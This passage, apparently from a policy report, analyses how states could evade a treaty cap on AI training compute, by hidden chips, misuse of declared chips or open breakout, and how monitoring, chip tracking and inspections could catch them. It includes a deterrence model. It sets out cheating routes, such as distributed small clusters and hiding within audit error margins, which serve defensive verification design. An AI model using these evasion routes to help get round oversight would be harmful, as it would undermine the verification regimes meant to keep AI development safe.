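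But a government has advantages that smugglers lack. It doesn't need to advertise for customers, it can take chips from its own factories without crossing a border, and it can order the companies involved to keep quiet. The smuggled chips also went to many separate buyers, while a government could gather its chips in a few places. Plan A's estimate covers the year before the deal, when foreign inspectors have no rights. The smuggling record is probably a fair guide for that year, but it is a much weaker guide to how many chips a state could divert once inspections had begun.

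### A worked comparison

To see what these numbers mean in practice, suppose that a violator wants to carry out a training run of 10^27 FLOP. That is a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. Suppose also that each H100e can perform 10^15 operations a second and that training gets 40% of that out of it. The time needed is

10^27 ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4) seconds.

This comes to 5 million seconds (about 58 days) with 500,000 chips, or 25,000 seconds (about seven hours) with 100 million. The table gives the same calculation for the other quantities in the scenario.

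| Chips available | H100e | Share of 200 million | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the hidden range | 200,000 | 0.1% | 145 days |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 58 days |
| Median hidden stock, before detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 19 days |
| High end of the hidden range | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 10 days |
| All of China's chips before the deal | 16 million | 8% | 43 hours |
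| Half the world's chips | 100 million | 50% | 7 hours |
| All American chips before the deal | 160 million | 80% | 4 hours |

This calculation illustrates scale and is not a forecast. Nobody knows whether 10^27 FLOP would produce a dangerous model. No developer could spread one training run over 100 million chips in different places and keep them all 40% busy, and developers would have no time to notice and fix mistakes in a run that lasted hours. Developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments before a large run. The result is also sensitive to technical assumptions. At the rate the MIRI draft uses in its own arithmetic, the 58 days would shrink to about 23.

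The ratio between the routes is more reliable than any of the times, because changing the speed or efficiency of the chips changes every row by the same factor. China could use 32 times as much computing power by racing openly as with a hidden project of 500,000 chips. For the United States, the ratio would be 320 with a hidden project of the same size.

The hidden project is small compared with the rest of the world's computing power, but it would pass the MIRI draft's limit in less than an hour and a half. Under a cap that low, even a project at the bottom of the hidden range would be a serious violation. Everyone else's larger declared stock of chips offers little protection, because those chips are not allowed to train anything comparable.

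### What an open violator can use at once

Declared data centres are already built, with power, cooling, networks and staff, so a government that decided to break the agreement would not have to buy or build anything. Under most proposed caps, these data centres would be running existing models for customers. The government could order the operators to drop those customers and start training. It would lose the services and the income, and would have to get past any locks the treaty had put on the chips.

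Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* gives a sense of what a whole country could do. It describes a hypothetical American national project that pools about 27 million H100e and could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. A hidden project with 500,000 similar chips would need 5,400 days, or nearly 15 years, to do the same work.

A hidden project probably couldn't keep going that long. In the discussion after the plan's release, a critic of the AI Futures Project pointed out that most AI chips may fail after about five years of use. The project would have to keep buying replacements, and each purchase would give investigators another chance to detect it. An open violator could keep replacing its chips unless other states cut off its supply.

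Other states could go much further by imposing sanctions, resuming their own training or attacking the data centres. Open violation therefore offers a great deal of computing power for an uncertain length of time. If rivals could disable the declared chips within hours, the violator might get less computation from 16 million of them than from 500,000 hidden ones. The AI Futures Project built its plan around this idea.

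### The threat to destroy the chips

Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. As Davidson describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either country caught the other cheating, it could stop the messages and bomb the other's data centres.

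This is meant to make the growth of computing power reversible. If the deal breaks down, the chips that countries added under it would be destroyed, according to a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Countries would also keep a reserve in what Davidson calls cold storage, equal to their holdings from before the deal, and the threat doesn't cover it. So even if the destruction worked perfectly, a country that broke out would still have something like the computing power in the lower rows of the table.

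The plan's "Deal Decline" supplement puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6% a year, and about 23% by 2033. An impaired deal wouldn't necessarily mean a race, but when the plan's own advocates estimate the risk this high, designers of a cap can't treat open violation as a remote possibility.

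### Davidson's dry tinder

Plan A holds back software improvements but lets the number of chips grow. In the most thorough critique of this choice, published by Forethought, Davidson compares the chips to dry tinder piled near a fire. They do no harm while the pause lasts, but if the deal failed, they would greatly speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

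His numbers come from the plan, in which the world's computing power grows about fivefold a year between 2030 and 2033 and more slowly after 2034. The stock is about 100 times larger by 2033 and about 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project also estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so the explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033, and by 2040 it would be about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

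Under Plan A, companies may invent new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium then decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke out could immediately use every banned algorithm as well as its chips. The plan also spreads chips more evenly between countries. By 2040 the United States would have 35% of them and China 20%, so a Chinese breakout would start from a far stronger position than it would today.

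Readers of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questioned the speeds because some research involves waiting. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips may allow more experiments at once, but the first results still take a week. Compressing a year of progress into a day would require getting around nearly every such delay immediately. This is a strong objection to the figure of 600, which extends a rule of thumb across four powers of ten. It is a weaker objection to the general point, because an explosion only five times faster would still leave other countries about ten weeks to respond instead of a year.

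The threat to destroy a violator's data centres is meant to eliminate its computing power before it can be used, but Davidson doubts that this would work. A violation might take days to detect, which could be too long. By the time of an attack, the violator might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism, sent troops to defend its data centres, or copied its new models elsewhere. His main worry is that the other side might choose not to act. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. Both countries would then fall back on their reserves, and China would go from having about half as many chips as the United States to having a tenth as many. China might therefore prefer racing to carrying out the threat.

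A violator that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild, so the plan makes those vulnerable to the rival's strikes too. By the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of both countries' physical economies. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, which are much milder. He suggests that governments might eventually have to let AI systems launch the strikes without human approval, which would be a surprising requirement for an AI safety plan.

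A second critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, adds that radar can show whether somebody has launched a missile, but no comparable signal marks the start of an intelligence explosion. A government might also trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, such as its economy depending less on AI chips than its rival's. One of the plan's authors replied that transparency plus the threat of destruction would still be a significant improvement on no agreement. That may be right, but being better than no agreement is a low standard. A treaty's designers would be safer assuming that an open violator would keep a large part of its chips for at least a few days.

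### More declared chips make hidden ones matter less

One reason to let the world's total computing power grow is that growth weakens the secret route. A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e is 0.75% of the total at the start of the deal. If the total grows a hundredfold while the hidden stock stays the same, that share falls to less than 0.01%. The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A. Such a project might gain a lot in a world that had shut down its chip industry, because no lawful project would be ahead of it.

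The critic who raised the problem of worn-out chips would accept that risk, and proposed destroying many of the existing chips, along with the chip factories and their machines. If such a deal collapsed, governments could revive it during the 10 to 20 years needed to rebuild the industry. Spies would probably find a covert project, and countries that had blown up their own factories would be unwilling to tolerate one. Under Plan A, a secretly built AI could help its owners seize huge data centres and armies of robots. Without a chip industry, even a successful project would have to build these from scratch, where others could see it.

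Davidson takes a position between the two, in which the number of chips is frozen and software improves slowly. He argues mainly that this keeps options open, because a government can add chips later if software proves too risky but is unlikely to choose to scrap data centres once they are worth trillions. He concedes that software leaks to covert projects in a way that chips don't. He also accepts that AI built from larger, simpler models may be easier to oversee, and is unsure which approach is safer.

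Choosing a limit on national chip stocks is difficult because a tighter limit leaves an open violator with less to seize but makes each hidden chip more valuable. Based on the numbers above, the open route looks like the larger problem for as long as danger depends on having more computing power than everyone else, though that may change.

### When fewer chips are enough

The comparisons so far assume that hidden and declared chips run equally good software, and that its quality stays the same. Algorithms are information, so a spy can carry them out of a laboratory, and under Plan A companies publish them anyway. The AI Futures Project says this is why it wants progress to come from chips.

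Suppose that a covert project with 500,000 chips received every algorithmic improvement, and that these improvements kept cutting the computation needed to train a model by a factor of three each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues report. Training a model that needed 10^27 FLOP at the start of the deal would take the project 58 days at first, about two days after three years, and less than six hours after five. By then, the project's chips could do what 100 million chips could do at the start.

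The declared projects would have gained just as much, so the ratio between them and the covert project would be unchanged. A rival with a two-hundredth of the chips is not much of a threat to countries that fear falling behind. But if they fear that anyone might build a superintelligence, the ratio doesn't matter, because the covert project only has to reach a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting easier to reach.

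Several things would slow the leak. Some improvements are hard to transfer, such as large libraries of training tasks or software tuned to a particular kind of hardware. Others help only at a scale that a covert project can't reach. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion estimated that about 90% of progress depends on scale. Davidson suggests slowing the leak further by designing legitimate software to run poorly on the chips a covert project is likely to have.

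A sudden breakthrough is harder to guard against. Readers asked whether the covert-project model allows for an entirely new design, closer to a human brain, that needs far less computing power. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that such leaps have rarely worked on much less computing power than the leading projects use, and that nothing about Plan A makes one more likely. That is a sensible starting point for a deal lasting a few years, but it is weaker over a decade in which many capable AI systems are doing research.

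AI research could also change the comparison. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The ratio of chips alone would imply a longer wait. Half of the scenario's 200 million chips are used for AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has. Applied in reverse, the AI Futures Project's rule gives a fivefold slowdown for every tenfold cut in computing power, which would make the covert project about 40 times slower. If the declared projects were one year from an intelligence explosion when the deal began, the covert one would be about 40 years away. This is a crude use of the rule, but if the true figure is closer to ten years than to forty, better algorithms must account for much of the difference, and the estimate depends on a guess about how fast they arrive.

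The delay also depends on which AI model the covert project starts with. A state that hides chips can hide a copy of its best model with them. If that model can only assist human researchers, the project still needs a large secret staff. If it can do most of the research itself, the project can be smaller and quicker, and fewer people can betray it. According to the plan, the odds look good if the deal begins a year before AI can fully automate coding, and better if it begins earlier. The plan describes covert projects as a much greater worry if the deal begins when an intelligence explosion is already well under way.

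## What must monitoring catch in each case?

A state that races openly uses data centres that inspectors already know about. Monitors have to report the misuse within hours or days, while other governments can still act. Ruling out secret cheating is harder, because monitors have to show that a state left nothing out of its declarations, and they can't do that by watching known sites alone. Most proposed methods help much more with one of these jobs than with the other.

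### Correct, complete and on time

Nuclear inspectors have worked with this division for decades. A state declares its nuclear material and activities, and the IAEA checks that the declaration is true (correctness) and omits nothing (completeness). The IAEA (2013) describes these checks as its right and its obligation. Its safeguards glossary divides the work into detecting the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the country.

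Nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared sites until the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991. In 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that inspections should verify that states' declarations are complete as well as correct, according to the US Department of Energy (2021).

Completeness is still much harder to establish. In 2024, 137 states had accepted both standard inspections and the stronger Additional Protocol. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use for 75 of them. For 61 others, it could vouch only for declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material, which doesn't mean it suspected them. The IAEA has also said that it can't address completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state. That is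 a problem for a compute cap because a state that is sneaking out only pretends to cooperate.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted an IAEA framework to chips. Under their scheme, organisations would declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check four things:

- whether the declared work took place as described;
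- whether that work followed the rules;
- whether declared clusters also did undeclared work;
- whether any undeclared clusters exist.

A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest one. The last two items correspond to the two forms of sneakout, which are secretly using declared chips and having hidden chips.

Inspectors also have to detect violations in time. The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on how long a state would need to turn a material into bomb parts. In the current IAEA glossary, this time is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. In an earlier edition, the goals were to detect a diversion within one month for material ready for use in a weapon, three months for material still in used reactor fuel, and one year for material that needed further enrichment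 or similar processing.

In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) pointed out that a month is several times longer than 7 to 10 days. He also thought both periods were far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from building a weapon.

For AI, the corresponding period is the time between the start of forbidden work and a finished model. In the worked comparison above, all of China's declared chips would complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 43 hours, while a covert project with 500,000 H100e would take 58 days. The MIRI draft's cap is 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times lower. At the same rate per chip, a declared data centre with 10,000 H100s would pass that cap in about 70 hours, or in 28 hours at the faster rate used in the draft. If inspectors visited such a site once a month, it could do at least ten times the permitted computation between visits.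 Declared sites therefore need continuous monitoring, with the goal of detecting a violation within hours.

Inspectors looking for hidden chips may have weeks to find them if the danger comes from very large runs. Either way, they need to find the violation before the training ends. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a system that reveals a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

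### Counting chips and checking where they are

Plan A's method of subtracting located chips from the total made works only if inspectors can confirm where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech way to confirm this, which governments could start using soon. Each country would report where its AI chips are and keep a register of owners and locations. Inspectors would visit the sites to check a random sample, and cameras could watch for removals between visits.

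Inspectors need a larger sample to detect a smaller loss. Suppose a site has declared 10,000 chips and moved 100 of them elsewhere. An inspector who picks chips at random has to check about 230 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, which the IAEA has used as a high detection probability. If only ten chips are missing, the inspector has to check about 2,100.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because a state could probably hide the data centres. Developers are getting better at training a single model across many sites, so a violator might not need one huge building. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after three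 years the same computing power would need only a quarter of the electricity.

Their second reason is that the treaty is about chips. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes to work other than AI, so inspectors searching all large data centres would mostly find ordinary computers, some of them running classified government networks. Their last reason is that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and inspectors can watch those far more easily than every building with a large power supply.

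These reasons are convincing for new chips but weaker for the millions that companies sold before anyone kept a register, because inspectors would have to trace those from sales records, declarations and tips. Scher and Thiergart still want governments to look for secret data centres, and they think the search may work if it only has to find sites with more than 50,000 chips. A year later, the MIRI draft gave a more optimistic figure of 10,000.

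Inspectors could also check the location of chips remotely. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise describes a study of location checks that he wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They compared physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and a form of geolocation based on "pings" met all four criteria.

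In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip must be less than 1,500 km away, half the round trip. A slow reply proves much less, because networks often cause delays. Each chip's secret digital key must also stay secure, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The researchers still see serious limitations in the ping method and would keep inspections for following up leads.

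The study was designed for American export controls, which need less certainty than a treaty does. Feldgoise says that stopping all smuggling would be impossible and that enforcement aims to disrupt large smuggling rings, so a method that produces good leads is worth having. Under a cap, inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip. A chip that does not respond gives them a lead only if somebody has registered it.

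Location checks are of little use against breakout, because a state that openly violates the cap can use its chips where it declared them. The checks might still provide an alarm. If thousands of registered chips stopped responding at once, other governments would have good reason to ask why.

### Small clusters, satellites and people

A cap on clusters also has to deal with clusters below the size limit. The MIRI draft originally set this limit at 16 H100e, counting only computing power. That version also banned smaller clusters from training a model together, but inspectors would have struggled to enforce the ban because the owner of a small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger.

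In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a second limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. Sixteen H100s with 80 GB each have that much. A cluster that exceeds either limit now has to register, so an unregistered cluster can often hold fewer chips than before. Using a simulator, MIRI estimated that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model across many small clusters and require five times as many sites. The simulator extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried, so both figures are rough.

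MIRI says the change closes the loophole, but the higher cost wouldn't do so by itself. Scher and Thiergart assume states might spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they want verification and enforcement to make it at least a hundred times harder, for example by making a banned run take that much longer. Doubling the cost falls far short of that. The larger number of sites probably matters more. MIRI expects the violator would need tens of thousands of them and would have to send technicians to each, so somebody would probably talk or a foreign intelligence agency would probably find a site. Inspectors might then trace its connections to the others.

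Satellites are less useful against a project like this. Baker and colleagues treat satellite and infrared images as supplementary methods because a determined state could hide a data centre underground or inside another kind of building. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, the covert project in Plan A would need about 600 megawatts if it used 500,000 H100s. That much power demand would stand out at a single site, but much less if it were spread across a hundred. Hiding a site is also risky, though, because it takes unusual construction work and the builders become potential witnesses.

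For this reason Baker and colleagues treat people as a separate source of evidence. They propose formal interviews, spying by national intelligence agencies, and whistleblower programmes in which staff regularly meet inspectors in private. Governments could set these up quickly and have plenty of experience with all three. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspections. Large AI projects also involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, leaving out staff at Microsoft, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models.

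Nobody knows how reliable this evidence would be. A government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the research, leaving fewer people who could report a violation. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so those contributor lists may already exaggerate how many people a secret project would need. Construction and maintenance workers would be harder to do without.

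Insiders are mainly useful against sneakout, but they could also give early warning of a breakout. A government that plans to seize its own data centres has to tell some of the people who run them, and a tip from one of them before the breakout begins might give other states days of warning that no sensor could provide.

### Watching what declared chips do

At a declared data centre, inspectors know how many chips there are and have to work out what the chips are computing. They can do this by accounting for the chips' time. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares how many of these each job took. Inspectors check the declarations, then work out whether the chip-hours left unexplained would be enough for a banned run.

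Baker and colleagues discuss several ways to check declared work. Inspectors could repeat random segments of a declared training run on trusted chips and see whether the results roughly match. If they do, the work probably took place, but the operator might have exaggerated how long it took. Power and temperature sensors could help detect such exaggeration, because the work would look unusually slow or the chips would use more electricity than it required. Devices on the network could also record samples of the data that chips exchange and compare them with the declared job. With the right security features, the chips could keep signed records themselves.

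Signed records would give inspectors the most detail, but inspectors would have to trust hardware that the other state controls and may have designed. Researchers have repeatedly broken security features of this kind. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Fixing flawed chips could mean replacing them, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. External sensors avoid the need to replace chips because engineers can add them to existing data centres. But they are less precise, and researchers haven't yet solved some of the problems in interpreting their measurements.

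Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical (chip security features, network devices and physical sensors), and the other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They think that any one layer could work alone if governments fully developed it, and that all six together would be hard to defeat. But they designed the system for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. At the rate used in the worked comparison, 2,000 H100s running for 60 days would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the MIRI draft's limit. A run only slightly over that limit might be too small for their methods to detect.

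An open race is easier to detect at a declared site because a state that has abandoned secrecy has little reason to disguise what its chips are doing. If a data centre dropped its customers and switched all its chips to training, even a coarse measurement like power consumption might reveal the change quickly. Repeating parts of the training run would give better evidence, but it would take longer and add little to what everyone could already see. Power consumption is less useful for detecting secret violations. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could use it to tell training from other work if a capable state was trying to disguise the training, and Baker and colleagues consider it too coarse to rule out hidden use.

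Some controls could also slow the race down. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal connections but an external one that is fast enough to carry a chatbot's answers and too slow for a big training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. To break out, a state would first have to rewire its data centres, which would take time and might be visible on the inspectors' cameras.

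### What a 6% error would allow

The most detailed recent plan for this kind of accounting concerns companies. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes slowing AI progress by limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

Each company would log every job's chip-hours, chip type and user and, depending on the work, the model, code or data involved. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company would convert chip-hours on different chips into a common unit, estimate how much computing power was idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of around 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities.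 An outside auditor would check the report.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand companies trying to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. If that means 6% of all the computing power covered, it is good enough for their own purpose. A company that reported spending 20% on capabilities might really be spending 26%, but that would still be a cut of about three-fifths from 66%.

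The same error would be a serious problem under a cap on training runs. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, 6% is 600 chips, which would exceed the MIRI draft's limit in about 48 days at the rate used in the worked comparison. Of the 16 million H100e that China holds in Plan A, 6% is 960,000, nearly twice as many as in the scenario's covert project. Those 960,000 could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 30 days. A violator could use the full margin all the time, so checking more often wouldn't average the error away.

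Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. According to Cochran, the measured amounts of plutonium differ from the expected amounts by about 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium processed. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, of which about 1% is plutonium, would have 4 to 8 kg a year unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. The largest plants handle ten times as much fuel, so Cochran thought a state could divert enough plutonium for a bomb from one of them in about a month without detection. The percentage error matters less than how the unaccounted-for amount compares with the amount needed to do harm.

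This kind of audit covers only the computing power within its scope, so it would not reveal chips that a state never declared. A state could also combine the two kinds of sneakout. If China hid 1.5 million H100e and secretly used 6% of its declared chips, it would have nearly 2.5 million. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for such combinations by setting each check's threshold below the amount that would be dangerous.

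For breakout, the size of the error hardly matters, because the violator uses all its chips. The reporting schedule matters more, because all of China's declared chips could complete nearly eight runs of 10^27 FLOP in two weeks. An inspectorate could use the same logs to catch breakout only if it received them continuously.

### When inspection itself is a danger

All of these methods give one state information about another's most valuable technology. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why arms control is so rare. As Daley explains their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a crisis or a war. A deal therefore needs a level of access that reassures one side without endangering the other, and that level may not exist. The problem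 is worst when states can't learn enough from outside and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen together.

Daley gives an example from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that would have required such intrusive inspections.

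AI data centres have this problem too. The same cluster may be used to serve customers, do permitted research and support military programmes. Inspectors who check how it is connected and how busy it is could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading company organises its research. Under a deal like Plan A, in which each side threatens to destroy the other's data centres, each side could also use a list of their locations to choose targets.

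Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors could check the secrets without seeing them. A developer could put its model, code and data into a small computing cluster that both sides had secured. The inspectors' tests would run inside, and only a short result, such as pass or fail, would come out. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines, and the developer would control what information left them. A chip feature called Confidential Computing could do something similar by running only a program that both sides had approved. The UK AI Security Institute has already tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and OpenMined. If fixed tests were too rigid, AI auditors might investigate more freely, and the two sides could wipe the auditors' memory afterwards. On the risk of targeting, Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear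 bases were.

Daley wants every monitoring system to let the inspected state verify what inspectors have collected, kept and disclosed. He considers this unproven against a hostile government. Even harmless-looking records may reveal a lot when a rival combines them with satellite images and data on hiring and purchases, and better AI will make such inferences easier. He expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, its rival becomes less certain and demands more access, and the fear of spying grows.

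Engineers are beginning to test whether the technical replies work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a project that has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Results like these should show how much information a monitoring device leaks and how easily a state could fool it.

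These techniques are most promising at declared sites, where they could help inspectors detect both hidden use and the start of an open race. They are much less useful for checking that every site has been declared. A sealed computer can confirm that a declared job followed the rules, but it can't rule out another cluster in a military building. To check that, inspectors may have to enter the building, which may hold secrets unrelated to AI. This is another argument for tracking chips from the factory, since the more chips inspectors can account for, the less reason they have to ask for access to such places.

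The table lists what monitors have to look for in each of the four cases. The times are for a run of 10^27 FLOP in the worked comparison, and a lower cap would shorten them.

| Route | Main signal | Required speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneakout with hidden chips | Gaps in supply-chain records, or tips from insiders and intelligence agencies | Weeks (500,000 H100e would finish in 58 days) | Inspectors never learn that the chips exist |
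| Sneakout with declared chips | Chip-hours that the declared work doesn't explain | Weeks (6% of China's chips would finish in about 30 days) | The cheating stays within the margin of error |
| Breakout by open defiance | Data centres drop customers and start training, or monitoring equipment stops reporting | Hours (all of China's chips would finish in 43 hours) | The warning leaves too little time to respond |
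| Breakout after lawful withdrawal | Formal notice, or preparations at known sites | Before the notice period ends | Inspectors lose access just as the race begins |

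## How likely must detection be before secret cheating stops paying?

Monitors can deter secret cheating without catching most of it. In the economic model Gan published in November 2026, a state stops gaining from cheating once it faces a 32% chance of discovery while its rival can still respond, even though cheating at that point would still succeed 68% of the time. The time to respond shrinks as both sides add chips. In the main example, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after less than nineteen months.

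### Four payoffs

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leader and a follower that agree to stop making their AI systems more capable. Both continue safety research and keep adding chips. Either could secretly keep advancing, which is sneakout, although he calls it a "breakout" if the rival doesn't respond.

He values survival at 1 for each country and sole control of the technology at another 4. Each country expects half of that control if both pause or both develop AI. The risk of a catastrophe that destroys all of this value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

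| Outcome for one country | Symbol | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries cooperate | C | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not answer | T | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | R | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | S | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both held back.

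### From payoffs to a detection rate

Suppose that one country complies and the other considers cheating. While the cheating continues, monitors make findings at random, at an average rate of m a month. A finding is useful only if it arrives within the response window of w months. The chance that none arrives in that time is e^(−mw), so the chance of timely detection is

1 − e^(−mw).

After a timely finding, the compliant country restarts its own programme and the cheat ends up in a contested race, worth R. Without one, the cheat gets T. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

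e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C.

The cost of monitoring drops out, because each country pays it in advance whether or not it cheats. Subtracting R from both sides and dividing by T − R gives

e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R) ÷ (T − R).

Taking logarithms then gives the minimum rate of findings:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w.

In the example, T − R is 2.2 and C − R is 1.5, and the logarithm of 2.2 ÷ 1.5 is 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ 12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme and would have a 32% chance of discovering it within 12 months. The cheat's average payoff is then 0.318 × 1.0 + 0.682 × 3.2 = 2.5, the same as it would get by cooperating.

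The chance of detection needed to deter secret cheating is low because a cheater loses more if caught than it gains if it succeeds. Compared with cooperation, its payoff is 0.7 higher if it succeeds and 1.5 lower if it is caught. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if success is more than about twice as likely as detection.

This kind of deterrence depends entirely on the would-be cheat's own calculation. If a government misjudges the odds, or wants control more than its rival supposes, it may try anyway, and the monitors will probably miss it, since its chance of success at the deterring rate is 68%. Reducing that chance to 10% would take ln(10) ÷ 12, or about 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate that deters. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a* puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the Plan A deal at around 20%. That estimate is lower than 68% partly because it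 allows for the possibility that neither country makes a serious attempt.

A single rate m also has to represent every way of cheating, so by Baker and colleagues' reasoning it should be roughly the rate for the weakest check.

### What each side will pay

In the example, monitoring at rate m reduces the value of cooperation to each country by 27 × m. A country accepts the agreement only if cooperation is still worth at least as much as the race it would otherwise face. The reduction can therefore be at most C − R, or 1.5, which limits m to 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month.

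m must be high enough to deter cheating but low enough that the countries are willing to pay for it. The minimum, 0.383 ÷ w, equals the maximum, 0.0556, when the window w is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

With a 12-month window, the most monitoring that either country would buy gives only a 49% chance of detecting cheating in time. Monitoring would have to become about 70% cheaper before they would pay for enough to reduce a cheat's chance of success to 10%. So even if countries can afford enough monitoring to deter a rational cheat, they may be far from able to stop someone determined to cheat anyway.

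### Why the window shrinks

The follower in the example starts six months behind the leader but needs 12 months to catch up once the leader has stopped. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. As the gap closes, it has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research. The leader therefore has 12 months to respond, assuming that it can restart as soon as it learns of the cheating.

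In the model, the number of chips doubles every six months, and four times as many chips make research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. The pause keeps both countries' AI systems at their current level, so the visible gap between them doesn't change. But a secret programme that begins later starts with more chips and closes the same gap in less time.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
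|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

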